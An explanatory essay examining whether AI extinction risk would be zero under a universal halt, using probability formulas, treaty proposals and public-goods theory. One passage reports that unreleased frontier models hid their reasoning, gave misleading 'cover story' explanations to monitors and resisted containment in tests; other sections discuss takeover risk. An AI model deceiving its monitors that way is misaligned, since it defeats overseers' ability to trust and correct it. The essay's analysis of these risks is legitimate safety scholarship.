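# Would AI risk be zero if everyone agreed to stop? How the answer depends on who "everyone" is

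## The argument and what "agreeing" can mean

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad, irreversible outcome. People who want a halt to AI development sometimes argue that this probability would be zero if everyone agreed to stop. They usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A halt is a stop to the development of more capable AI, unlike a slowdown, in which development continues under limits.

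The strongest form of the argument is that a superintelligence can kill people only if somebody builds it, so it will kill nobody if nobody does. This is close to true by definition, and it is appealing because it requires no theory of what a superintelligence would want or how well anyone could control it.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, develops a fuller version of the argument. It reduces the case for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and the paper describes four ways in which one might. Scientific barriers could stop progress. Humanity could ban the research, which the paper calls a "cultural plateau". Powerful systems could have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people could reliably detect and disable the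 systems that do. In this model, a successful ban brings the probability of destruction by AI to zero, but this follows from how the paper defines its terms. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, and a cultural plateau is a ban that keeps AI below that level.

A real halt comes with no such guarantee, because its drafters may draw the line in the wrong place. Cappelen and colleagues think disaster may not require superintelligence. Millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be enough if they ran weapons systems and large parts of the economy, and a ban on superintelligence alone would permit that. They also consider a ban on anything beyond current systems, whose boundary would be fuzzy, and more radical bans on machine learning or on programming languages. The argument is therefore very strong about death by superintelligence and much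 weaker about other harm from AI. Even for superintelligence, nearly all the difficulty is in deciding who "everyone" is and what counts as agreeing.

### What p(doom) measures

Estimates from the autumn of 2026 vary widely. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, though he disclaimed any precision. Harford also describes a project in which the forecasts made by AI systems were much lower, with the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below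 5% by 2050.

Some of this is real disagreement. An AI that killed everyone within ten years would have killed a billion people well before 2050, so the AI forecasters must also rate Hubinger's event at under 5%. Irving's 50% is harder to compare because it has no deadline and could mean either the chance of the whole sequence or the chance of death once somebody has built the AI. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King complained that different quantities go by the same name. They include the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives, given that it arrives.

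People also disagree about what counts as doom. Some mean extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes only about extinction. Cappelen and colleagues also count a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. They leave out the case where AI systems rule but allow people considerable personal freedom. Many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, would object to that omission because they regard disempowerment by AI as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rises rapidly, according to *quick polls on agi doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

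The claim of zero risk is hard to dispute if "risk" means only extinction by superintelligence. If it also includes permanent loss of control, the claim holds only if the kinds of AI that already exist could not cause it, since a halt would not remove them.

### The estimate under a halt and the overall estimate

"P(doom) would be zero if everyone stopped" is a conditional estimate: it gives the probability of catastrophe on the supposition that a halt holds. An overall estimate also has to allow for the chance that no halt happens, or that one happens and fails. The two are connected by a standard rule of probability, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

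P(doom) = P(halt holds) × P(doom | halt holds) + P(halt fails) × P(doom | halt fails)

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a halt has a 10% chance of holding, and the risk is 1% if it holds and 40% if it doesn't. The overall risk estimate is then 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.361, or about 36%.

Replacing the 1% with a true zero lowers the total from 36.1% to 36.0%, so with these inputs it hardly matters whether advocates of a halt are exactly or only nearly right about zero. The chance that the halt holds matters far more. It would have to rise from 10% to about 56% to halve the overall risk. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a halt would remove practically all the danger and have a p(doom) of 36%.

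In this sum, "fails" covers futures in which nobody signs anything, a government signs and then runs a secret programme, or the agreement lasts fifteen years and collapses. The 40% is an average over all of them. "Holds" also needs a length of time. Cappelen and colleagues want a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they suggest that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". A ban is much more likely to last eighty years than several thousand, so the same person could reasonably enter very different numbers for P(halt holds) depending on which period they had in mind.

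The formula also shows what is right about the slogan. In the example, 36 of the 36.1 percentage points come from futures without a lasting halt, and people can decide whether there is a halt. An overall p(doom) hides this because it sounds like the chance of something we can only wait for, such as an asteroid strike. It can also mislead listeners about what the speaker wants, since one person may have a low p(doom) because they think AI is harmless and another because they think humanity will probably stop in time. Irving, despite giving a pessimistic 50%, writes that our actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. Gowers reports a similar view from Jacob Tsimerman, who gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term, than better mathematical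 theory. The slogan also doesn't depend on anyone's exact figure. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford reports, but someone who agrees with Hinton can still conclude that not building superintelligence removes the danger from it.

### Causing a halt and learning of one

A forecaster who estimates the risk "given that a halt holds" is also assuming other things about the world. Governments presumably trusted one another enough to negotiate, found some way to check compliance, and resisted a large temptation. A world like that probably handles its other AI problems better too. An advocate of a halt instead needs to know how much risk would remain if people brought a halt about in the world as it is, rivalries included.

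A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose 20% of possible futures are cooperative and 80% are quarrelsome. A halt holds in 40% of the cooperative futures and 2.5% of the quarrelsome ones, or 10% overall, as before. Suppose also that the risk under a halt is 0.5% in a cooperative future and 3% in a quarrelsome one, where rivals have more reason to turn existing AI into weapons. Learning that a halt has held raises the probability that the world is cooperative from 20% to 80%, and the risk given that news is 1%. If somebody could instead impose a halt on every one of these futures, the share of cooperative ones would stay at 20%, and the average risk would be 2.5%.

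The first figure is evidential and the second is causal. The causal figure is the relevant one because "If everyone agreed to stop, the risk would be zero" is a claim about what stopping would do. The 40% for a failed halt can also be read either way, since failure is evidence of a world prone to conflict. Subtracting 1% from 40% therefore does not show how much risk a halt would remove.

News of a halt need not be good news, either. Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents are one of the likelier routes to a ban, and that a larger accident is more likely to produce one, as long as enough of humanity survives to impose it. A halt that followed an AI system killing a great many people would come with grim evidence about AI. They also describe a ban imposed by rulers who fear that AI will upset a status quo that favours them and who want to entrench their own authority. The risk remaining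 after a halt would probably differ between these cases.

### Five things "agree" can mean

Saying that an actor agrees to stop can mean that it believes it should stop, says so in public, makes a binding commitment, complies with that commitment, or makes everyone under its authority comply. The slogan makes it easy to start with the first meaning and end up assuming the last.

Cappelen and colleagues differ from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly on how much believing AI is too dangerous would achieve. Cappelen's group argues that all the relevant parties could agree that highly capable AI is too risky and still fail to ban it, because each developer stands to gain enormously from success, everybody shares the risk, and a developer who drops out leaves its rivals running. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that a government in that position has not understood the threat. They think people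 who expect defection are imagining a technology with a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In their view, building superintelligence with anything like present understanding is suicide, and a government convinced of this would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it.

Whether a government would choose to build superintelligence depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks that is. Let p be the probability it assigns to superintelligence killing everyone, D the loss if that happens, and W the benefit if it doesn't. For a government with no rivals, going ahead is worthwhile only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD. At p = 5%, the benefit has to be more than a nineteenth of D. At p = 95%, it has to be more than nineteen times D, and few leaders would value any benefit that highly. The calculation changes if a rival is going to build superintelligence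 regardless, because staying out no longer avoids the danger. So Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that shared certainty of death would remove most of the motive to race. But that belief would have to be very strong and very widespread, and "AI is too risky" is a much weaker belief. A government that thinks the risk is 5%, and calls that unacceptable, can sincerely agree that the world should stop and still race if it expects others to.

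Public statements bind nobody. Irving's essay calls for a pause in AI development now, but it doesn't commit any developer to stopping. An actor becomes a party to the halt by making a legally binding commitment, such as signing a treaty. An actor that could develop dangerous AI and has made no such commitment remains an outsider. But a party still has its laboratories and chips after signing, and it can defect, openly or in secret. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose published position is about as close to the slogan as any, call for monitoring and strict enforcement of a ban, with military force as a last resort, rather than relying on agreement alone.

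They also describe how the leader of a rogue state might think the danger imaginary and still hold back, because a coalition of great powers has promised to treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. A halt therefore doesn't require every actor to believe in the danger, and belief alone isn't enough to bring one about. Superintelligence is prevented if everyone able to build it complies.

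A government that agrees to stop must also make other people stop. A president may sign in good faith while a company, a military laboratory or a group of engineers in the same country carries on. Cappelen and colleagues point out that commercial rewards tempt companies and that many machine learning engineers want to build more powerful systems for the sake of the work itself. Saying "China agrees" or "the United States agrees" is therefore a claim about what a state can make its citizens do.

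### Who is able to build it

How many people "everyone" includes depends on what it takes to develop dangerous AI. The most visible requirement is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Specialised chips supply most of it, and Cappelen and colleagues describe these chips as scarce and extremely difficult to manufacture. Governments could therefore control AI development by monitoring the chips, restricting their use or banning the production of the most powerful ones. As long as training a frontier system takes a very large number of these chips, fairly few actors must comply.

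Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If research into methods continues during a halt, a compute limit that keeps dangerous AI out of reach one year may fail to do so some years later, and actors who were once too small to matter would begin to matter.

Open-weight models also increase the number of people who would have to agree. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and modify it. Axios mentions that freely available models from China and from American companies could help bad actors. A developer that joins a halt can stop publishing new weights, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

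## The risk that remains if everyone stops and complies

If every company, government and laboratory able to build superintelligence joins a halt and none of them cheats, that rules out death by superintelligence. The residual risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe under the agreement, is still above zero because the halt leaves much AI in place and may create new dangers.

Far more people can use AI than could ever build superintelligence. Someone could download an existing model and plan an attack with it without violating a halt on development, and a company could likewise keep running models it trained before the agreement took effect. An AI system that acts against its operators' wishes would not be a party to the agreement.

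### Models that already exist

Some existing models worry the people who made them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced have hidden their reasoning or produced misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them. Unreleased models were also behind several safety incidents, including what Mills calls the Hugging Face hack, named after a company that hosts AI models.

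The sources are anonymous, and a model that defeats a containment test is still far from being able to kill everyone. Mills notes that no internal model yet far surpasses human intellect in virtually every field. But if a halt began tomorrow, these models would still be on the companies' servers. Staff are already debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

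*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats a model held at a fixed level of capability as carrying some hazard for every month it exists. If a laboratory pauses, learns nothing, and then resumes the same path with the same compute, it faces all the original risks plus that monthly hazard multiplied by the length of the pause. A pause can still reduce the total risk if compute keeps growing, because the laboratory then passes through the later stages faster. If the halt never ended, the later risks would disappear and only the hazard from existing models would remain.

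Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long halt. If existing AI had a hypothetical 0.02% chance each year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the total risk would be about 0.2% over ten years and 1.6% over the eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest might be enough. The yearly risk probably wouldn't stay constant, though, because defenders could keep patching software and preparing for pandemics while attackers' AI tools stopped improving.

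The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a treaty that would let people keep using today's AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted it, insist that the world must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a model could already cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI development, they think governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would take more invasive measures than the draft contains. A year after the draft was published in November 2025, Mills's sources report that the models that are hardest to contain are advancing rapidly in cybersecurity and AI research, so a halt agreed now may need the controls that Scher and colleagues left out.

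Nobody can switch off the downloaded copies of an open-weight model the way a company can switch off a model it has kept to itself, so those copies will be available for misuse however long the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues list large cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police-state surveillance among the possible misuses of advanced AI. They think humanity could probably survive such catastrophes, and they expect extinction to come instead from AI systems able to disempower humanity permanently.

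How much misuse adds to p(doom) therefore depends on how doom is defined. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would not count as extinction, and neither would a government that used existing AI to make its rule permanent, but both might count under Cappelen and colleagues' broader definition.

### What different halts leave out

Most proposals for a halt would stop only some AI development. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes some agreement that in a successful pause, governments would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more compute than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses of AI would remain legal, perhaps under a regulator like the one for medicines.

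Scher and colleagues propose a stricter cap that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using the existing one.

If the only rule were a cap on training compute, even full compliance wouldn't guarantee that nobody builds superintelligence, because algorithmic progress would continue. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady improvement. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might need far less still. Nobody knows what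 scale of training is dangerous, which is one reason Scher and colleagues set the cap so low.

For the same reason, they would also forbid research that advances general AI capabilities. That would close most of the lawful routes to superintelligence, if the drafters identify the right research. The ban would cover certain work in machine learning, might later extend to other approaches if they began to look promising, and would exempt AI for specific applications such as self-driving cars. Somebody could still make an important discovery in a field that the ban doesn't cover. A research ban also wouldn't address models that are already trained.

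Shutting down existing systems would remove the danger that Mills's sources describe, if companies deleted their unreleased models, and would prevent anyone from misusing AI through the companies' own services. Downloaded copies would survive unless everyone who held one deleted it, and far more people hold copies than develop models. A shutdown alone would achieve little, since developers could train replacements. Together with the cap and the research ban, it would probably bring the risk of extinction by AI as close to zero as any agreement can. People would also lose everything they now use AI for, and Scher and colleagues, who want to preserve safe uses, don't propose a shutdown.

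### Attempts to put a number on it

Few people have estimated the risk under a halt. One old set of figures comes from the comments on a 2023 post by Connor Leahy and a co-author called Gabe. Leahy and Gabe argued that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level across the board, should already have stopped. They put the chance that everyone dies if it continues at more than 10%, and said that many people in AI safety believed this without saying so publicly. A commenter who doubted that so many people believed it offered some personal estimates, with the warning that they were "not well considered":

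| Condition | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| An executive order in 2024 pauses the scaling-up of AI | 25% |
| A law passed in 2024 creates a good regulator that demands evidence of safety | 5% |
| Full international coordination pauses all AI-related progress for ten years or more, starting with hardware | 3% |

The scaling pause helps only modestly because hardware and algorithms could keep improving during it. The commenter thought a sufficient pause would look more like asking the chipmakers to mostly shut down. Regulation helps much more, partly because the imagined regulator would stop development where that seemed necessary. The commenter added that the 5% depended heavily on details and political support.

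The 3% includes the risk after the ten or more years are up, so it isn't an estimate of the risk while a halt holds. The commenter also allowed for the other good things that would probably be happening in a world capable of such coordination. That makes the figure evidential rather than causal, and imposing the same pause on the world as it is might well leave more than 3%. The estimates also date from a time of much weaker models, and two of the four conditions had to come about in 2024.

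*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives newer figures for the risk of an AI takeover, from 7% under the most demanding of five plans to 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to reduce the risk. The plans are strategies for dealing with misaligned AI, not versions of a halt, and a takeover need not mean extinction, so the 7% can't simply replace the 3%. In both sets of figures, though, the risk in the best case is above zero but less than a tenth of the risk in the worst.

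### Dangers from the halt itself

A critic can accept that a halt would prevent death by superintelligence and still object that it would make other disasters more likely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some of them, such as development moving into covert programmes, don't arise if everyone complies.

Other risks would remain even if everyone complied. States could accuse one another of cheating and end up in conflict even if nobody had cheated, because a state that complies may be unable to prove it. A recession could leave countries fighting over what they see as a fixed pool of resources. The world would be exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, which more advanced AI might have helped to reduce. Enforcing the halt could also push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues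 admit that authoritarians could abuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but they think the present race is worse in this respect, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

Nuclear war and natural pandemics would remain possible as well. A halt doesn't obviously make either more likely in a given year, but humanity would face them for longer without whatever protection a well-behaved superintelligence could offer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this background risk with the risk of deploying AGI. In one example, humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct each year from other causes, and the risk from deploying AGI falls by a tenth each year. Waiting another year adds about 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk from other causes, so it is worth waiting until the AI risk is down to about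 1%. If the AI risk starts at 50%, that takes about 38 years. Other threats are therefore a reason not to wait forever, but with these inputs a long delay is still worthwhile.

### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

Bostrom's main argument is about individual lives. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

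He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends on how much life people stand to gain. If success added only 20 years, the same calculation would put it at one in three.

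Since people can also wait for safety to improve, Bostrom works out how long they should. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. In the simplest version, life expectancy is highest with a launch after

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if the result is negative. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the answer is a little over nine years, and the launch goes ahead with a 19% chance of killing everyone. The same inputs gave 38 years and about 1% in Binder's example. Nearly all of the difference comes from what each calculation treats as the cost of waiting. Bostrom counts every individual death, at 2.5% of people a year, while Binder's example counts only the extinction of humanity, at 0.1%.

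Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once AGI exists and researchers can test the real system. He therefore tends to favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, so a halt today would come too early in his view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and older people have more to gain from an early launch on Bostrom's reckoning, but he is worried about AI killing him before he reaches 65. That worry is understandable even for someone who accepts the arithmetic, because few people, as Bostrom acknowledges, would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. Allowing for this risk aversion lengthens Bostrom's recommended delays somewhat.

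A larger limitation is that Bostrom considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom tells a reader that this is not the stance he would endorse all things considered.

### AI-caused extinction or any lost future

Bostrom's argument is no reason to raise the probability of AI-caused extinction under a halt. Someone who dies of old age in a world without superintelligence has not been killed by AI, and humanity carries on. Bostrom uses p(doom) to mean the probability that AI causes human extinction, and he argues that a high p(doom) may be worth accepting. That is compatible with p(doom) being practically zero if nobody builds superintelligence.

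His objection does apply if "zero risk" means that humanity's future would be safe. At Binder's illustrative rate of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about an 8% chance of going extinct from other causes during an eighty-year halt. And if "doom" includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, a permanent halt might itself count as doom, however comfortable people's lives were. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban.

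Most of the best-known proposals call for temporary limits. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, quoted in the 2026 paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting their proposed restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, among other conditions. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), and its researchers don't think people can prevent it altogether. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually.

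None of these intentions would bind whoever was in charge fifty years later. Bostrom thinks competition would probably stop a delay from lasting indefinitely, and he worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing. A halt that everyone obeys removes that competition, so it is more likely to become permanent than one that some violate. To last, it would still need the support of every capable state for generations, including states that came to think they could build superintelligence safely.

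If the halt eventually ended, a delay of several decades might do very little harm to humanity's long-run future. Bostrom found in earlier work that even very long delays can be worthwhile for future generations if they reduce existential risk. The delay would mainly harm people alive today, many of whom would die before it ended.

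## How the estimate changes when someone is left out

The estimate of about 1% residual risk holds only if everyone able to build superintelligence joins the halt and obeys it. But one government may never sign, and another may sign and build superintelligence anyway. A rough calculation shows how much each case would raise the risk.

Let r be the risk under perfect compliance. Let b be the chance that a particular outsider builds dangerous AI while the halt lasts, c the chance that a particular party does so despite having agreed, and d the chance that building it is catastrophic. If these dangers are independent, the chances of escaping them multiply, and the total risk R follows from

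1 − R = (1 − r) × ∏(1 − b·d) × ∏(1 − c·d)

where ∏ means multiplying together one factor of (1 − b·d) for every outsider and one factor of (1 − c·d) for every party.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six actors could build superintelligence, r is 1% and d is 50%. If all six join and comply, the risk is 1%. If all six join but each has a 2% chance of cheating, the risk is 6.8%. If one of them stays out instead and has an 18% chance of building superintelligence, the risk rises to 14%, and with two such outsiders it is 21%.

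R is zero only if r, every b·d and every c·d are all zero. So for each actor, it must be certain either that they won't build superintelligence or that building it would be safe. People who call for a halt don't believe that building it is safe, so in their view the risk is zero only if every b and every c is zero. They also have the most reason to worry when an actor doesn't sign, because the higher d is, the more each outsider adds to the total risk.

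Published views of d vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two rival states choosing between racing and pausing, uses a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. That figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would put d much higher. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods.

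d also has to cover the time after somebody switches the system on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that people might prevent catastrophic misuse for a while but suffer it later, once the technology or the people in charge have changed. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly points out that even a very small failure rate can produce many failures in a system that people use millions of times.

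### Small yearly chances over twenty years

An outsider that is unlikely to build dangerous AI in any given year may still build it eventually. If each of n outsiders has the same chance h of doing so each year, the chance that at least one succeeds within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^(nT). For two outsiders at 1% a year over 20 years, that is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%.

| Outsiders | Yearly chance for each | Somebody builds it within 20 years | Catastrophe if d is 15% | Catastrophe if d is 95% |
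|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 33% | 5.4% | 32% |
| 10 | 1% | 87% | 24% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% | 2.9% | 17% |

The 95% is closer to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares. Nobody knows the yearly chances, so the ones here are only illustrations. Ten outsiders who each have a 0.1% chance per year of building it are about as dangerous as one outsider with a 1% chance. For their combined chance of building it within 20 years to stay below 1%, each of the ten would need a yearly chance of about one in 20,000.

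How long the agreement has to last matters as much as who joins it. Over eighty years, two outsiders, each with a 1% chance a year, have an 80% chance of producing at least one dangerous system between them. Assuming a constant yearly chance is a simplification, since algorithmic progress would raise it over time, while ageing chips and better enforcement would lower it.

### Why multiplying can mislead

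The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, an online tool that compares pausing AI with developing it openly, shows how high an estimate can get when the risks from many laboratories are combined. Its default pause scenario has twelve secret laboratories, each with a 38% chance of causing doom, which puts the risk from unaligned superintelligence at 99.7% (1 − 0.62^12).

The result is a useful illustration, but it isn't evidence about pauses. The default inputs came from Grok 4.2, a language model. The Lifeboat Foundation also thinks that an enforced pause would drive development into secret projects, and describes having fewer than ten laboratories as "very unrealistic". The 99.7% therefore applies only to a halt that twelve laboratories ignore.

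Even for twelve secret laboratories, the calculation assumes that one laboratory's failure does not make the others' failures more likely, which is hard to believe. They would probably train similar models on similar chips, using methods copied from whoever had been in the lead, and they would all face the same alignment problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that verification, guardrails on running systems and alignment during training all leave important ways for a system to fail. If that is right, every builder shares the problem. If some standard method does work, most of the twelve would probably have it.

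In the extreme case, where the laboratories all succeed or all fail, twelve of them are no more dangerous than one and the risk is 38%. In a less extreme case, alignment might be equally likely to be hard, with each laboratory having a 71% chance of disaster, or fairly easy, with each having a 5% chance. Each laboratory's average risk is still 38%. But the chance that at least one of the twelve fails is almost 100% if alignment is hard and 46% if it is fairly easy, so the overall risk is 73%.

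Shared causes also affect whether outsiders build superintelligence. A single crackdown could stop them all if they depend on the same smuggled chips, and a single leaked discovery could enable them all to build it. If ten outsiders each have a 1% chance per year of building it, the chance that at least one will do so within 20 years is 87% if they are independent, but 18% if they all succeed or fail together.

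Correlation doesn't always make this much difference. However the actors are linked, the chance that at least one of them builds dangerous AI is at least the highest individual chance and at most the sum of them all. For ten outsiders at 0.1% a year, those limits over 20 years are about 2% and 20%. Assuming independence gives 18%, which is close to the worst case. Because of the lower limit, correlation can't bring the risk to zero while any outsider has a real chance of building dangerous AI.

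Safety engineers usually worry about correlation because it can make safeguards fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing, where disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation has the opposite effect on ten builders who each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, because one failure is enough. The risk is 65% if their failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many alignment techniques share ways of failing. If so, d is higher for each builder, but the number of builders matters less.

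These comparisons hold each actor's own chance fixed, but one actor's behaviour may change another's chance. In a post about countries outside their proposed agreement, MIRI's researchers worry that states may abandon the agreement and join the race if they learn of a forbidden project and doubt that anyone can stop it. In that case a rise in b also raises c, and the total risk goes up. The risks can also move in opposite directions. As *Against racing to AGI* notes, learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic might make catastrophic misuse more likely.

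The factor r is also not independent of the other factors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives separate formulas for misaligned AI, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure, but three inputs appear in all four. Hostility between rivals, for example, would probably raise both r and the number of outsiders. The product formula is therefore a reasonable way to see which omissions matter, but it gives a poor estimate of p(doom).

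### A halt as a weakest-link good

One outsider can matter so much because the others' restraint doesn't compensate for what it does. With carbon emissions, cuts by nine states leave less carbon in the atmosphere than there would otherwise be, even if a tenth state makes none. But if nine states refrain from building superintelligence and the tenth builds one that kills everyone, their restraint has only delayed that outcome.

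Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes public goods by how individual contributions combine. For an ordinary public good they add up. For a weakest-link good, the amount that everyone gets is the smallest contribution:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The standard illustration, which goes back to Hirshleifer's article, is a low-lying island where each resident builds the dike on their own land. The sea comes in where the dike is weakest, however high the others have built. In a halt, each capable actor refrains from building superintelligence for some number of years, and the world goes without it only for the shortest of those periods.

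MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the pause they propose "cannot fully eliminate the risk" without global coverage, and that a single reckless project outside the agreement could nullify every party's sacrifices. They still expect an incomplete agreement to slow such projects and make them easier to detect.

Encouragingly, Hirshleifer shows that people underprovide weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, because nobody can slack and count on others to make up the difference. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed the theory's predictions about free riding. A government that fears superintelligence is in the same position as the islander, since letting its own laboratories continue would defeat everyone else's restraint.

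But this works only if the actors want the good. In a correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) works through a case with two people, one of whom is willing to contribute less. The outcome settles at the most that person will contribute, which is below the efficient level, and no effort by the other can raise it. By the same reasoning, a voluntary halt would last only as long as the least worried capable state wanted, probably too short a time for the others. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary may see no value in restraint.

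Hirshleifer's opposite case is a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts. Finding a cure for a disease is roughly like this, since one success can serve everybody. The two scenarios in Lifeboat's calculator have different risks partly because they use different rules. Under a pause, every secret laboratory has to get alignment right. Under open development, 24 of the 30 laboratories share their research, and one success among those 24 can protect everybody, so the risk from unaligned superintelligence is 9.7%. If all 30 had to succeed independently, the same 8% risk per laboratory would give an overall risk of 92%.

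The right rule depends on what happens after someone builds a safe superintelligence. Publishing a safe method doesn't force a careless competitor to use it, so catastrophe remains a weakest-link problem unless the first safe superintelligence can stop later dangerous ones. If it can, it could presumably do so even if a secret laboratory had built it. The product formula leaves out this possibility, so it may overstate the risk from a long list of builders when d is fairly low. When d is close to 1, the first system will hardly ever be safe, so it could rarely provide this protection.

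### The most optimistic actor decides

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when many actors can each take some step alone, the one who takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimates its benefits. By that argument, the weak link in an agreement to stop AI is likely to be the state or company that most overestimates the benefits of continuing. In the paper's example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the costs are too high, but one disagrees and sprays, and the temperature falls for everybody.

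No agent in the model has to be selfish or especially foolish. Each wants to act only if the initiative is good for the world, but estimates its value with some random error. The highest estimate determines what happens, even though the group's average judgement may be very good. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly concludes that the initiative is worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes that mistake is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

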